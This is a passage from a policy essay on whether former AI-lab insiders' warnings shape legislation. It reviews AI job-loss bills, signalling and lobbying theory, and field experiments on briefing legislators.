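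The recommendations, which are older still, include a 32-hour week without loss of pay, giving workers at least 20% of the stock in large companies, and letting them elect 45% of the board. Sanders campaigned for the stock and board proposals in 2019 and introduced a bill for the 32-hour week in March 2024. Forecasts about AI gave him a new argument for policies he already wanted, much as Saunders and Toner gave Blumenthal and Hawley a new argument for their framework.

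### Bills to count the losses

Hawley, the Republican who later invited Kokotajlo to testify, introduced the AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act in November 2025 with Mark Warner, a Democrat. The bill would require large companies and federal agencies to report to the Department of Labor every quarter how many people they had laid off, hired or retrained because of AI, and how many positions they had left unfilled because of it. Existing layoff counts miss these unfilled positions. The department would publish the results.

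When he announced his bill, Hawley said that experts projected unemployment of 10% to 20% within five years. He didn't name the experts, but the figures are Amodei's. The most influential forecast in this debate therefore seems to have come from the head of a frontier lab.

The bill would produce better data than anyone has now, but like New York's tick-box, it would rely on companies to decide that AI was the reason for a cut, and saying so could hurt them with staff or customers. Unfilled positions are even easier to leave out, because a manager may never have advertised them. The Workforce Transparency Act would make reporting voluntary. Companies would accept that more readily, but those with the largest cuts would have the most reason to stay silent, so a low total would be nearly impossible to interpret. If companies instead had to report their AI use, economists could link those reports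 to existing payroll records and compare hiring at firms that use AI heavily with hiring at firms that don't, without asking employers why they cut jobs.

A viral post can reach lawmakers faster than any of this. In February 2026 Matt Shumer, who runs an AI start-up and had not come from a frontier lab, warned of huge white-collar job losses in an X post that drew more than 75 million views. Fox Business asked Obernolte and Senator Elizabeth Warren about it that week, and Warren said she was deeply concerned that millions of people could lose their jobs.

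### What unions have asked for

Unions have focused on how AI is used in the workplace. At a New York State Assembly hearing in December 2025, Sam Wheeler, who heads the Writers Guild of America East, a union with 7,500 members across the media, asked for guardrails to protect journalists and the public. He said his union was not trying to put AI "back in the box" (WXXI News, *Assembly hearing addresses how AI is affecting New York's workforce*, 2025). *Making AI Work for Labor* (Rodriguez, 2026) sets out a similar position for DC 37, a union of New York City employees. DC 37 accepts AI that supports its members, opposes AI that replaces them, and wants a say in how employers use it.

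Congress has heard the same emphasis. In *Testimony of Sara Steffens*, Steffens drew on nearly 20 years in the labour movement to warn a House subcommittee about the AI tools that employers use to manage staff. A worker can have a serious complaint about such a tool even if she keeps her job. A union can bargain over the tool this year, which it can't do with superintelligence, and it doesn't need a forecast of national unemployment to make its case.

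Union leaders and former insiders appeared at the same New York City hearing in October 2026, The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* reports. One of the measures before the council called for a study of how algorithmic tools affect jobs, according to BKReader's *AI Could ‘End in Human Extinction’*. But Menin had already proposed a working group on AI and employment in August 2024, before she became Speaker. That bill lapsed at the end of the session, according to intro.nyc's *NYC Council Introduction 1003* (2024).

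The council passed a narrower bill on 18 December 2025, according to PoliticsNY's *Bills outlining civil service protections against artificial intelligence and discrimination* (2025). The bill, by Nantasha Williams, was to set up a task force on how AI affects the city's own employees. Williams had introduced it in 2024, when Coxon was still training models and Turner still worked at Google DeepMind.

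## Why a legislator might believe a former insider, in theory

Political scientists and economists have several theories that can help explain how a former insider's warning could lead to a law, and so help us tell when a warning affects a bill. They developed these theories to explain other things, such as farm bills, job applications and military threats.

### Getting an issue noticed

John Kingdon's 1984 book *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* is the usual starting point. As DeLeo, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis summarise it, policymaking has three streams. In the *problem* stream, people argue over which conditions a government should fix. In the *policy* stream, specialists work out proposals, often years before anyone wants them. The *politics* stream consists of elections, public opinion and changes of office. Major change becomes likely when the three come together in a *policy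 window*, which is usually brief. Most windows close before anyone uses them, and proposals that weren't drafted before the crisis often arrive too late.

The dispute over OpenAI's exit agreements fits this account well. Vox's report made the problem public, the "Right to Warn" signatories had specific requests ready within weeks, and protecting whistleblowers already appealed to both parties. A bill followed in a year, but it has not passed. *From Agenda Setting to Policy Adoption* (Signé, 2026) separates the question of why some problems reach the agenda from the question of why some policies that reach it never become law.

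*Three habits of successful policy entrepreneurs* (Cairney, 2017) draws on many studies that use Kingdon's ideas to describe the people who get through both stages. These people frame a problem, have a solution ready, and act when policymakers have a motive to choose it. Former insiders are well placed to frame a problem, but they vary more in whether they bring a solution. Toner brought six to the Senate, but a former insider who offers only a probability that humanity loses control of AI gives a committee no proposal to consider.

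Baumgartner, Jones and colleagues (2006) explain in *Essays on Policy Dynamics* why policy can stay almost still for years and then change suddenly. Specialists handle most issues out of public view, because Congress and the president can deal with only a few at a time. When a single interest dominates those specialists, it has a *policy monopoly*, which depends on a favourable public image of the subject. American nuclear power had one while people associated it with economic progress and technical skill, and began to lose it when opponents raised images of danger and environmental damage. AI companies also benefit from an image of progress and expertise, and a critic who helped to build the technology is hard to dismiss as ignorant of it. American government also gives such critics many places to make their case. Kokotajlo took much the same message to the Senate and to a city council within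 five days.

A sudden change in policy is difficult to credit to any one witness. Federal spending on crime and justice doubled in real terms between 1969 and 1972, after press coverage, public concern and congressional hearings on crime had all risen together. Baumgartner and colleagues concluded that nobody could say which of the three was the main cause. The Hugging Face break-in, Coxon's resignation thread and Hawley's hearing came within three months of one another, so their effects will be hard to separate for the same reason.

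*Setting the Agenda for AI* (Schiff, 2022) found that experts did more than the public to drive the early American agenda on AI. *Framing contestation and public influence on policymakers* (Schiff, 2024) compared about five million public tweets about AI with messages from members of Congress between 2017 and 2021. It found that attention in Congress followed public attention to AI, but only when people were discussing its economic side. If that still holds, public worry about jobs would move Congress more readily than public worry about extinction, which is the former insiders' main subject. But the data end well before ChatGPT's release, and public discussion of AI has changed a great deal since.

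### Why legislators discount talk

A warning is *cheap talk* if the speaker gives up nothing to make it and the listener can't check it. Crawford and Sobel (1982) showed in *Strategic Information Transmission* that a speaker who knows more than the listener and wants something slightly different can credibly report only a range through cheap talk, and conveys less as their goals diverge.

Suppose danger runs from 0 to 1. A senator thinks every level equally likely and wants rules exactly as strict as the danger warrants. A witness knows the true level but wants rules 0.1 stricter than that. If the senator took exact reports at face value, a witness who saw 0.5 would report 0.6. The senator would expect this and subtract 0.1, the witness would add more to compensate, and the senator would end up learning nothing from exact reports.

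The senator can still believe a vaguer message. The witness says "low" when the danger is below 0.3 and "high" when it is above, and the senator sets the rules at the midpoint of that range, 0.15 or 0.65. A witness who sees exactly 0.3 wants rules at 0.4, which is equally far from both, so the witness never gains by sending the wrong message. If the rules they wanted differed by only 0.01, the witness could distinguish seven levels of danger, but if they differed by 0.25 or more, the senator would learn nothing from the testimony.

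The disagreement that matters is between the rules the witness wants and the rules the senator would want if she knew everything the witness knows. A serving executive with stock options probably wants looser rules than she would, which is one reason Hawley liked witnesses who had left. Giving up equity removes a motive to play down the danger, but a new job can create new motives. The head of a nonprofit that warns about AI will raise money more easily if the danger looks large. The manager of an AI investment fund gains when people expect fast progress, and may lose from rules that slow it. Someone who sells safety tests gains from a law that requires them. Any of these people may be honest, but a senator who can't tell should rely more on the general direction of their testimony than on its exact numbers. She should give extra weight to anything that goes against the speaker's interest,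 such as a fund manager's call for limits on computing power.

In Lohmann's (1993) model of lobbying, from *Information, Access and Contributions*, groups whose interests match those of a policymaker's constituents get access without contributing and report truthfully, while groups with conflicting interests must contribute before the policymaker believes them. On that view, senators invite former insiders without requiring donations because they assume these insiders want roughly what voters want.

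Documents work differently from talk. Kartik's *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* contrasts cheap talk with models of *verifiable disclosure*, in which people can withhold information but can't lie. If OpenAI had logs that cleared it, it would probably release them, so a sceptical legislator can treat a refusal as a bad sign. This reasoning fails when there is an innocent reason for silence, such as a company's trade secrets or a former employee's confidentiality agreement.

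Cheap-talk models also assume that the speaker knows the truth. Nobody knows the probability of an AI takeover, so a former insider who shares a senator's goals and speaks honestly can still be wrong.

### What giving up equity proves

A *costly signal* is an act that is more believable because someone who didn't mean it would lose a lot by doing it. Spence (1973), in *Job Market Signaling*, used the example of employers who can't observe ability and so look at education. Able workers are worth 2 to an employer and others are worth 1. Each unit of education costs able workers 0.5 and others 1. Suppose employers pay 2 to anyone with at least 1.5 units and 1 to everyone else. Able workers get the education because they keep 2 − 0.75 = 1.25, which is more than the 1 they would earn without it. The others would keep only 2 − 1.5 = 0.5, so they don't. Employers can then identify able workers by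 their diplomas, even if the course taught nothing. If education cost both groups the same, they would make the same choice and employers couldn't use diplomas to tell them apart.

A sincere person and an opportunist who each give up $1 million in equity lose the same amount, so the sacrifice can distinguish them only if they gain different amounts by leaving. Spence counts psychological burdens as well as money. Suppose that someone who truly fears the lab's work would pay $1.5 million to be free of it and able to speak, while an opportunist expects $600,000 from fees and a new job. Only the sincere person resigns. If raising the alarm becomes a good career and the opportunist can expect $1.2 million from it, both resign, and a legislator can't tell from the sacrifice which one is sincere.

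Kokotajlo's refusal to sign OpenAI's agreement was a strong signal by this standard, because he expected to lose most of his family's wealth. OpenAI's later promise to leave vested equity alone doesn't weaken the signal, since he could not have counted on that promise when he refused. Toner lost less by leaving the board. She had been at CSET since its founding, according to ChinaTalk's *Helen Toner Takes the Reins at CSET*, and she kept working there. Her credibility depends more on reputation, which Spence regarded as the alternative to costly signals for people who appear in a market repeatedly. A witness who hopes to be invited back could damage her reputation by exaggerating.

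Later work divides costly signals into types. Fearon (1997), in *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests*, argued that governments make threats believable either by sinking costs, such as the expense of mobilising troops, or by tying their hands with public commitments that would be damaging to break. Quek (2020), in *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, added installment costs, which the sender incurs over time, and reducible costs, which the sender incurs immediately but can recover by following through.

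Forfeited equity is a sunk cost, and years of lower pay outside the industry are an installment cost. A forecast with a date ties the forecaster's hands because everyone can see when it fails, but Hinton's prediction of mass unemployment has no date, so it doesn't tie his. If a founder puts her savings into an auditing firm and can earn the money back only by doing the audits, her cost is reducible.

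Quek also tested all four in experiments. With sunk, installment and tied-hands costs, a low-cost signal was no more credible than a free one, but a high-cost signal was much more credible. Reducible costs were the only kind that added credibility even when they were small. Quek was studying international politics, and testimony may work differently, but the results suggest that a senator would find a former insider more credible for giving up most of their savings, but not for giving up a bonus.

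In October 2023, a month before she left OpenAI's board, Toner and two co-authors published a CSET brief that applied the four types to governments and AI companies. One of its examples of tying hands is a public commitment to test AI models. Such a commitment works only if outsiders can find out when a company breaks it.

Spence noted that a signal can be informative about one quality and useless for another, because how hard it is to send may depend on only one of them. Resigning is easier for people who are more worried, but skill at forecasting makes little difference, so someone with poor judgement may give up a fortune as readily as someone with good judgement. Similarly, an investor who would lose heavily if AI stalled has shown that he believes in rapid progress, but not whether he thinks it is dangerous.

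### How many warnings should worry a legislator

Even a well-run lab with thousands of employees will probably lose someone who goes on to raise the alarm. Suppose a lab has 2,000 staff, and that each year 0.1% of them resign and warn the public if the lab is safe, or 0.3% if it is unsafe. The expected number of warnings is then two a year from a safe lab and six from an unsafe one. Suppose also that a legislator initially thinks there is a 10% chance that the lab is unsafe, which is odds of 1 to 9.

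The chance of at least one warning in a year is 86% at the safe lab and nearly 100% at the unsafe one. Under Bayes' rule, the headline multiplies the legislator's odds that the lab is unsafe by the ratio of those figures, about 1.15. It should barely change her mind, because she would have been almost as likely to read it if the lab were safe.

Six warnings are much stronger evidence. If people decide independently whether to warn, the number of warnings follows a Poisson distribution, the standard formula for counts of rare events. If *m* is the expected number of warnings, the chance of exactly *k* is *m*ᵏe⁻ᵐ/*k*!. The chance of exactly six is 1.2% at the safe lab and 16% at the unsafe one, a ratio of about 13 to 1.

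| What the legislator learns or assumes | Odds multiplied by | Chance the lab is unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | – | 10% |
| At least one warning | 1.15 | 11% |
| Six warnings, each person deciding alone | 13 | 60% |
| Six warnings, in two groups of three | 2.4 | 21% |
| Six warnings, at a lab where two a year would come anyway from staff hired already worried | 1.2 | 12% |
| Six warnings, at a lab whose contracts silence half of those who would speak | 99 | 92% |

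In the simple model, *k* warnings multiply the odds by 3ᵏ/e⁴, or roughly 3ᵏ/55, so four or more count against the lab and three or fewer count in its favour. If the legislator knew that exactly one person had resigned and warned all year, she should be reassured. She can't learn this from a hearing, because she sees the witness without learning how many others resigned and warned.

The model is less reliable when people influence one another. If resignations come in threes, with one person deciding and two colleagues following, then six warnings represent only two independent decisions, and the multiplier shrinks to its cube root. Something like this probably happened at OpenAI in 2024, when the leaders of the Superalignment team and many of its researchers left after the same struggle for resources. Counting each departure separately would overstate the evidence, although the struggle may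 be a good reason for concern.

Warnings from former staff are also weaker evidence when a lab hires people because they worry about AI, as safety teams do. Suppose the lab has 50 extra employees of this kind, and 4% of them resign and warn every year whatever the lab does. The legislator should then expect four warnings from the safe lab and eight from the unsafe one, so six warnings would barely help to tell which kind of lab it is. With 100 such employees, the legislator should expect six warnings even from a safe lab.

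Lohmann (1993), in *A Signaling Model of Informative and Manipulative Political Action*, reached a similar conclusion about protest movements. In her model, some extremists protest whatever they privately know, so a sensible leader discounts the turnout to account for them. The leader changes policy only if the estimated number of moderates who took part passes a threshold. Coxon's work on pretraining suggests that he was closer to a moderate than someone hired to look for dangers would be. Other moderates in the model don't care enough to go to the trouble of protesting, so the leader never learns what they know. Many uneasy lab employees may be in that position.

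Contracts that forbid criticism make warnings rarer at safe and unsafe labs alike, whereas hiring worried people makes them more common. When staff are bound by such contracts, a warning is therefore stronger evidence that a lab is unsafe, and silence is weaker evidence that it is safe.

All these results depend on the 0.1% and 0.3% figures, which nobody has measured. If an unsafe lab lost only 0.15% of its staff this way, six independent warnings would raise the legislator's belief to about 32% instead of 60%. She could improve the estimate by asking every lab how many people leave its safety teams each year and why.

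### Help for legislators who already agree

Hawley, Blumenthal and Sanders were all worried about AI before they invited former insiders to speak to the Senate, which makes them an odd audience if the aim was to change minds. Professional lobbyists also spend most of their time with allies, rarely approach the undecided and avoid their opponents.

In *Lobbying as Legislative Subsidy*, Hall and Deardorff (2006) argue that most lobbying helps legislators act on views they already hold, rather than changing those views. Legislators care about many issues and have too little staff time for any of them. Lobbyists specialise, so they can give a like-minded legislator analysis, speeches, amendments and advice on how colleagues will vote.

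The size of the effect depends on how much the legislator already cares about AI. Suppose her office has 200 staff hours a week and spends a tenth of them on AI. A former insider supplies 20 hours' worth of finished work on the issue. If the office keeps its priorities in the same proportions, it now has the equivalent of 220 hours and puts 22 into AI, so 18 of the 20 donated hours in effect go to other issues. An office that spends 60% of its time on AI would go from 120 hours to 132. Hall and Deardorff think that real lobbying is closer to a *matching grant*, because the legislator has to put in her own effort to use the help. A draft amendment is useless until an aide sets aside other work for it, so matching draws more of the office's time to the lobbyist's issue.

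Unlike vote-buying, this theory explains why legislators give so much time to groups with no money or voters to offer. It also favours former insiders who now run organisations, whereas the cheap-talk theory counts against them. A researcher who resigned last month can offer little besides testimony, while a nonprofit director with ten staff can answer an aide's questions every week and help redraft a bill overnight. The director's job gives a senator reason to discount the director's forecasts, but it also makes the director more useful to her. Companies can afford to provide far more of this help than nonprofits can, and Hall and Deardorff worry that legislators who do nothing improper will still end up working hardest for the interests with the most to spend.

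Hall and Deardorff still expect lobbyists to try persuasion when a legislator has only a weak preference, a public vote is likely, and the result is in doubt. They think these three conditions seldom hold at once. Most federal AI bills don't meet all three, since few reach a vote.

### Predictions to test

These theories disagree in places, but together they give four predictions that evidence could contradict.

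1. **Briefings change what legislators work on more than how they vote.** Effects should appear in questions, letters, hearings and new bills before they appear in roll calls. A study that found changed votes without any extra activity would count against Hall and Deardorff.
2. **Legislators who already care about AI respond most.** Theories of persuasion put the largest effect among the undecided instead, so an experiment that briefs both groups at random could distinguish them.
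3. **A neutral source persuades the undecided better than an advocate does.** Researchers could send the same facts under different names. If Quek's results carry over, telling legislators that the advocate gave up a fortune should narrow the gap, and mentioning a small sacrifice should not.
4. **Attention becomes law mainly where a bill is ready and few people can block it.** Baumgartner and colleagues expect public priorities to come through more faithfully where institutions put up less resistance. City and state measures should therefore pass sooner than federal ones after the same warning, and bills drafted before a crisis should do better than bills drafted in response to it.

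## Experiments on briefing legislators

A *field experiment* tests whether a message influences legislators by choosing at random which of them receive it. If the groups are large enough, legislators who receive the message will be similar to those who don't in party, seniority and interest in the subject, so a later difference too large for chance must come from the message. Without random selection, the two groups may differ from the start. Hawley was already worried when he invited Kokotajlo, and senators who share a worry are more likely to turn up. If the senators who heard Kokotajlo in September 2026 now take more interest in AI than their colleagues, that doesn't show he changed anyone's mind.

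### Emails about AI

The experiment closest to the former insiders' subject took place in late 2021, a year before ChatGPT's release. For *Narratives and Expert Information in Agenda-Setting* (2023), Schiff and Schiff worked with an AI think tank to email more than 7,300 state legislative offices, nearly all of those in the United States. Some legislators received a story, such as the wrongful arrest of Robert Williams after a facial-recognition error. Others received factual information with a fact sheet. A control group received only a description of the think tank and a link to its website. Each type of email came in two versions, one about economic and geopolitical competition and one about ethics.

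Schiff and Schiff measured engagement by counting clicks on the links, registrations for a webinar that December, and attendance at it. Expert information and stories were about equally effective, raising engagement over the control group by 28% and 34% respectively. The ethical version did as well as the economic one.

These percentages are relative to the control group's rate, which neither the abstract nor Schiff and Schiff's account for the London School of Economics gives. A 34% increase could mean a rise from 5% of legislators engaging to 6.7%, or from 20% to 26.8%. The control group's rate was probably at least 4% or 5%, because if the three groups were equal in size, a 28% increase from a lower rate would not be distinguishable from chance.

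A click shows curiosity, and the person clicking may have been an aide. The emails also linked to different pages, so the increase may be partly because people would rather open a story about a wrongful arrest than a think tank's home page. The experiment did not measure whether any legislator went on to sponsor a bill or vote differently.

Offices in states that had not yet legislated on AI engaged more, as did those in legislatures with more staff and longer sessions. Both ways of framing AI worked about equally well regardless of party, but that may have changed, because legislators have probably now heard what their party thinks about AI. *How New Issues Become Polarized* (2026) draws lessons about cooperation between the parties from 2019 to 2022, when states considered more than 150 pieces of legislation on AI and algorithmic tools.

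The result for stories is mildly encouraging for former lab staff, who can offer both a personal story and technical knowledge. But an organisation sent the emails, so the experiment did not test whether a sender's past job at a lab makes a difference.

### One briefing from two messengers

*The Limits of Lobbying* (Camp, Schwam-Baird and Zelizer, 2023) measured whether legislators publicly supported particular proposals, which is a harder test than clicks. It reports four experiments in two state legislatures between 2016 and 2018. The first involved 81 of the 99 members of a Southern state's lower house and 16 bills to help veterans. One bill would have reduced state revenue by cutting income tax for disabled veterans, and business groups opposed another that encouraged paid leave on Veterans Day.

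A citizen advocate and a staffer gave legislators the same information face to face. The advocate was a disabled veteran who had interned in the legislature and interviewed its members on his own public-access television show. The staffer worked for the Veterans' Caucus, a group of legislators interested in veterans' issues. The researchers randomly assigned 24 legislators to the advocate, 29 to the staffer and 28 to neither. Each briefing covered four randomly chosen bills.

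Legislators cosponsored 16.3% of the bills on which they had no briefing, 13.5% of those assigned to the advocate and 26.7% of those assigned to the staffer. The staffer therefore seems to have raised support by 10.4 percentage points, but more than half of that gap arose because by chance the staffer was assigned a disproportionate share of the briefings on two bills that were popular anyway.

For example, suppose that 80% of legislators would cosponsor each of the two popular bills and 7% would cosponsor each of the other 14. The average cosponsorship rate across all the bills is about 16%. If the popular bills make up a fifth of the staffer's briefings instead of an eighth, the average for those briefings is about 22%, even if the briefings have no effect. Camp and colleagues corrected for this by comparing briefed and unbriefed legislators on the same bill, which reduced the difference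 to 4.0 points.

That figure is an *intention-to-treat effect*, the average difference between legislators assigned a briefing and those not assigned one, whether or not the briefing took place. The staffer met only 25 of the 29 assigned legislators. Dropping the other four would break the randomization, because legislators who miss a meeting may be busier than the rest or less interested in veterans. It is better to keep all 29 and assume that the assignment had no effect on the four who never had a meeting. The whole effect then comes from the 86% who did, so the effect per meeting held is 4.0 ÷ 0.86, or about 4.7 points. A charity deciding whether to fund briefings should use the 4.0 figure, since some legislators will always cancel. The 4.7 figure is more relevant to a former insider who is already meeting a legislator.

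Both figures are very uncertain. The estimate of 4.0 has a standard error of 3.1, so its 95% confidence interval runs from about −2 to +10 points. The interval for the effect per meeting is slightly wider. The abstract of *The Limits of Lobbying* calls the staffer's information "influential", a stronger claim than the corrected estimate supports.

The contrast between the two messengers is uncertain too. The corrected estimate for the advocate is −1.2 points, with a standard error of 2.1. The gap between him and the staffer is therefore 5.2 points, and chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about one time in six. The experiment is only weak evidence for the theory that legislators trust a neutral source more than an advocate.

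The advocate is probably the closest equivalent to a former insider in any of these experiments. He had first-hand experience of his subject, believed in his cause, and knew many of the legislators. He met with 22 of his 24 legislators, but there is no sign that he won cosponsors. The confidence interval for his effect still includes a gain of almost 3 points, which could matter to a campaign short of a few signatures.

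### Requests that hardly anyone granted

The other three experiments took place in a Northern state with a well-staffed, full-time legislature. In 2016 a lobbyist for a private college emailed 210 legislators and asked them to tweet their support for two items in the state budget. Each legislator also received a one-page research report on one of the two items, chosen at random. Three legislators tweeted about the item covered in their report, and six about the other item. The lobbyist tried again the next year with 206 legislators, sending the reports by post as well. This time five tweeted about the item covered in their report, and seven about the other item.

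In the last experiment, the president of a trade association for colleges emailed 96 legislators about student aid and did not email 100 others. No legislator in either group tweeted.

Such tweets were too rare for the experiment to detect a modest effect. A 34% increase, the size that Schiff and Schiff found for stories, would have raised the number of tweets from six to eight, which can't be distinguished from chance in an experiment with 210 legislators. The results do rule out a large effect, such as the research report persuading one legislator in ten to tweet.

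Camp and colleagues note that their lobbyists arrived after other people had largely settled what the bills would contain. Information might have more effect when a member is still deciding what to propose. They also cite an earlier experiment by Alan Yan, in which a phone call from an interest group's staff did not make state legislators more likely to support the group's bill. There was some evidence that calls from constituents did.

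### A clearer result from the caucus office

The best evidence that a briefing can win public support comes from a study in the same Southern legislature, a year before the advocate's experiment. For *Legislating while Learning* (2018), Zelizer worked as an intern for the Veterans Caucus and gave the briefings himself. He assigned each of 76 legislators a briefing on 4 of 16 bills and met 74 of the legislators in person within three weeks. His handouts explained the problem each bill addressed, how it would change the law and what it would cost. He told legislators that the caucus had not endorsed any of the bills.

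Each legislator was briefed on some bills and not others, so Zelizer could compare how often the same legislator cosponsored bills with and without a briefing. The 76 legislators provided 1,216 combinations of legislator and bill. Legislators cosponsored the bill in 74 of the 912 combinations without a briefing (8.1%) and 41 of the 304 with one (13.5%). After adjusting for differences between bills and between legislators, the effect was 5.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 8.4). The relative increase is about 60%, but a typical bill would gain only about five cosponsors in a chamber of 99.

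One of the bills had a serious drafting error, and the briefings on it were critical. Among legislators who weren't briefed, 78% cosponsored the bill and 93% voted for it. Briefed legislators were about 16 points less likely to cosponsor it and 17 points less likely to vote for it. Only about 19 legislators were briefed on this bill, so these figures are rough, but they suggest that legislators took in what they heard and weren't just being polite to a visitor. They are also rare experimental evidence about a recorded vote, which, according to theories of lobbying, should be harder to influence than cosponsorship.

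Using this experiment and a repeat the following year, Zelizer also estimated that sharing an office with a briefed colleague had nearly 80% as much effect as a briefing, though only for bills that reached the floor. If so, some legislators in the control group learned about the bills from colleagues, and comparing them with briefed legislators slightly understates the effect of briefings. A former insider who convinces one legislator may also reach others without meeting them.

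The setting was unusually favourable to lobbying. Legislators there had few staff, and the legislature had abolished its committee on veterans' affairs some years earlier. None of the 579 registered lobbyists represented a veterans' group, so a well-prepared visitor could give legislators information they lacked. Legislators already inclined to support a bill responded most, which fits the view that lobbying mainly helps allies.

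Camp and colleagues say their staffer was the same one as in this earlier experiment, so both estimates seem to depend on how good one briefer, Zelizer himself, was. Combining the two estimates, with more weight on the more precise one, gives an effect of about 4.8 points, with an interval of roughly 2 to 8. This is decent evidence about one capable staffer in one legislature, but much weaker evidence about staffers in general.

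### Who attends, and where

Members of Congress are harder to reach than state legislators. Kalla and Broockman (2016), in *Campaign Contributions Facilitate Access to Congressional Officials*, studied a summer 2013 campaign by CREDO Action, a liberal group that wanted Congress to ban a chemical. The group emailed 191 House members' offices to ask for a meeting with about a dozen local people, all of whom had donated to political campaigns. It described these people as donors in its emails to a randomly chosen third of the offices and as constituents in the rest.

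The label made little difference to whether an office agreed to meet. About 43% agreed to see constituents and 48% agreed to see donors. But the member or chief of staff met with only 3 of the 127 constituent groups (2.4%), compared with 8 of the 64 donor groups (12.5%). The emails did not say that anyone had given to that member, so a general reputation for giving was enough to improve access to senior people.

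Someone who writes to a congressional office without an introduction will therefore probably meet a junior aide. Former insiders have other ways to reach senior people, such as fame or an invitation from a committee, but no experiment has measured how well those work. This experiment also doesn't show that access changes minds. Only nine of the 191 members cosponsored the bill during the study. The proportion was the same in both groups, and several of the nine had never answered the email.

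Where a meeting takes place may matter as well as who attends. *Social Lobbying* (Grose, Lopez and colleagues, 2022) reports an experiment by a lobbying firm on all of California's state legislators. The firm asked a third of them for a meeting in their offices and a third for a meeting in a restaurant, and did not contact the rest. In both kinds of meeting, the lobbyist asked the legislator or an aide to back a policy on social media. Legislators in the restaurant group did so more often than those in either other group.

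The size of the effect is unclear. In Good Authority's *When lobbyists and legislators socialize*, the researchers put it at over 25 percentage points, while Camp and colleagues cite the same study for an effect of 12 points. The distinction between being assigned a meeting and attending one cannot explain a doubling, because Good Authority reports that most legislators in both groups accepted. In a group of 40, a third of California's 120 legislators, the two figures amount to about ten and about five extra supporters. One of the four researchers is also a partner at a lobbying firm, K Street Consulting.

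The researchers suggest that people are more relaxed and less often interrupted away from the office, and that giving up the time signals commitment. If they are right, a private dinner or an afternoon on one of Kokotajlo's tabletop exercises might persuade more legislators than five minutes of testimony. The restaurant meetings were least effective with legislators whose views were far from the interest group's, so a dinner is unlikely to change an opponent's mind.

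### Changes in the policy itself

*How Research Affects Policy* (Hjort, Moreira and colleagues, 2021) studied Brazilian mayors, who can adopt many policies on their own authority. This brought it closer to measuring changes in what a government does than studies of cosponsorships and tweets. At a 2016 convention for newly elected mayors, the researchers invited 881 of 1,818, chosen at random, to a 45-minute session on research about reminder letters to taxpayers. The letters are cheap, and several trials had found that they increase tax payments. Of those invited, 37.9% came.

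Between 15 and 24 months later, the researchers asked municipal officials whether their town sent reminders. About 32% of towns in the control group did. Attending the session raised the probability by 10 percentage points. Reversing the earlier calculation gives the effect of an invitation, which is about 0.379 × 10, or 3.8 points. This is close to the effect of assigning a legislator to the caucus staffer.

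The experiment with mayors is the best evidence that an hour of information can change policy more than a year later, but the policy was easy to adopt because nobody lobbies against reminder letters and a mayor doesn't need 60 Senate votes to send them. The researchers note that some mayors may have acted because the session reminded them about unpaid taxes, not because of the research.

They also ran an experiment on how 764 municipal officials, mostly mayors, weigh evidence. The officials estimated the benefits of a programme for young children, saw the result of a real study and then revised their estimates. On average they moved their estimates towards the study's result, but about a quarter did not change theirs. The officials gave larger studies too little extra weight. A study from Colombia had 10.9 times as many participants as one from Jamaica, which on standard assumptions would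 justify 10.9 times as much weight relative to an official's earlier belief, but the officials gave it only 1.8 times as much. If American legislators are similar, one vivid witness may influence them almost as much as a careful survey of lab staff would.

The closest equivalent in Congress is a long-running programme that introduces congressional offices to researchers who study issues the offices already want to work on. *To Support Evidence-Based Policymaking, Bring Researchers and Policymakers Together* (Crowley and Scott, 2023, in *Issues in Science and Technology*) describes a trial that randomly assigned 96 offices either to this support or to a control group. Offices with the support were no more likely to introduce bills about children and families, but their bills on those topics used the language of research differently. Penn State, where the programme is based, reports that these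 offices sponsored over 20% more bills containing such language, and that members came to value research slightly more.

Crowley and Scott report similar results for bills on substance abuse and human trafficking, and in state legislatures. However, a bill that mentions a randomised trial can still be bad, and the people who built the programme also evaluated it. The trial suggests sustained help from experts changes what legislators write more than how much they write. That is a reason for former insiders to work patiently with a few offices rather than make a single appearance.

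### Why the results seem to conflict

The table shows the main results. Unless marked as relative, effects are in percentage points and compare everyone assigned to a treatment with the control group. Ranges in brackets are 95% confidence intervals.

| Study | Messenger | Outcome | Control group | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schiff and Schiff | AI think tank, by email | Clicks and webinar | Not stated in the abstract | +28% for facts, +34% for stories (relative) |
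| Camp and colleagues, first experiment | Citizen advocate, in person | Cosponsorship | 16.3% | −1.2 (−5.3 to 2.9) |
| Camp and colleagues, first experiment | Caucus staffer, in person | Cosponsorship | 16.3% | +4.0 (−2.1 to 10.1) |
| Camp and colleagues, second experiment | College lobbyist, by email | Supportive tweet | 2.9% | −1.4 (−4.1 to 1.3) |
| Camp and colleagues, third experiment | College lobbyist, by email and post | Supportive tweet | 3.4% | −0.9 (−4.2 to 2.4) |
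| Camp and colleagues, fourth experiment | Trade association president, by email | Supportive tweet | 0% | 0 |
| Zelizer | Caucus staffer, in person | Cosponsorship | 8.1% | +5.0 (1.6 to 8.4) |
| Grose and colleagues | Lobbyist, in a restaurant | Support on social media | Not stated in the summary | +12 or over +25, depending on the account |
| Kalla and Broockman | Constituents described as donors | Meeting with member or chief of staff | 2.4% | +10.1 |
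| Hjort and colleagues | Research session for mayors | Policy in use | 32% | About +3.8 |
| Crowley and Scott | Researchers, over time | Bills with research language | Not stated in the article | Over +20% (relative) |

The two results are compatible, even though the AI emails seem to have worked and the college lobbyist's emails do not. A 34% increase on the 2.9% in the lobbyist experiment would have been about one percentage point, which is inside that experiment's confidence interval. Much of the apparent conflict comes from comparing relative increases with absolute ones, and from treating "no detectable effect" as "no effect".

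Cosponsoring a bill is also a bigger commitment than clicking on a link. A click takes a second, voters never find out about it, and some people open a fact sheet to look for weaknesses in it. Cosponsoring puts a legislator's name on a public list that an opponent can use at the next election. This difference may explain why newcomers to AI, who have more to learn, engaged most with the emails, while legislators already close to the cause, who are readier to commit themselves, responded most when asked for public support. The email experiment is therefore good evidence that former insiders could get legislators' attention, but it provides little evidence about whether they could persuade them to cosponsor a bill.

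Neutral messengers did better overall, but only the first veterans experiment with both messengers gave the same information through a neutral source and an advocate. The college lobbyist differed from the caucus staffer in almost everything else too, including the state, the subject, the use of email and the request for a tweet. Among former insiders, Toner, who now works at a university research centre and presents options, is fairly close to the staffer. Kokotajlo asks for specific limits on what companies may do with their compute, so a legislator would reasonably treat him as an advocate, however well informed he is.

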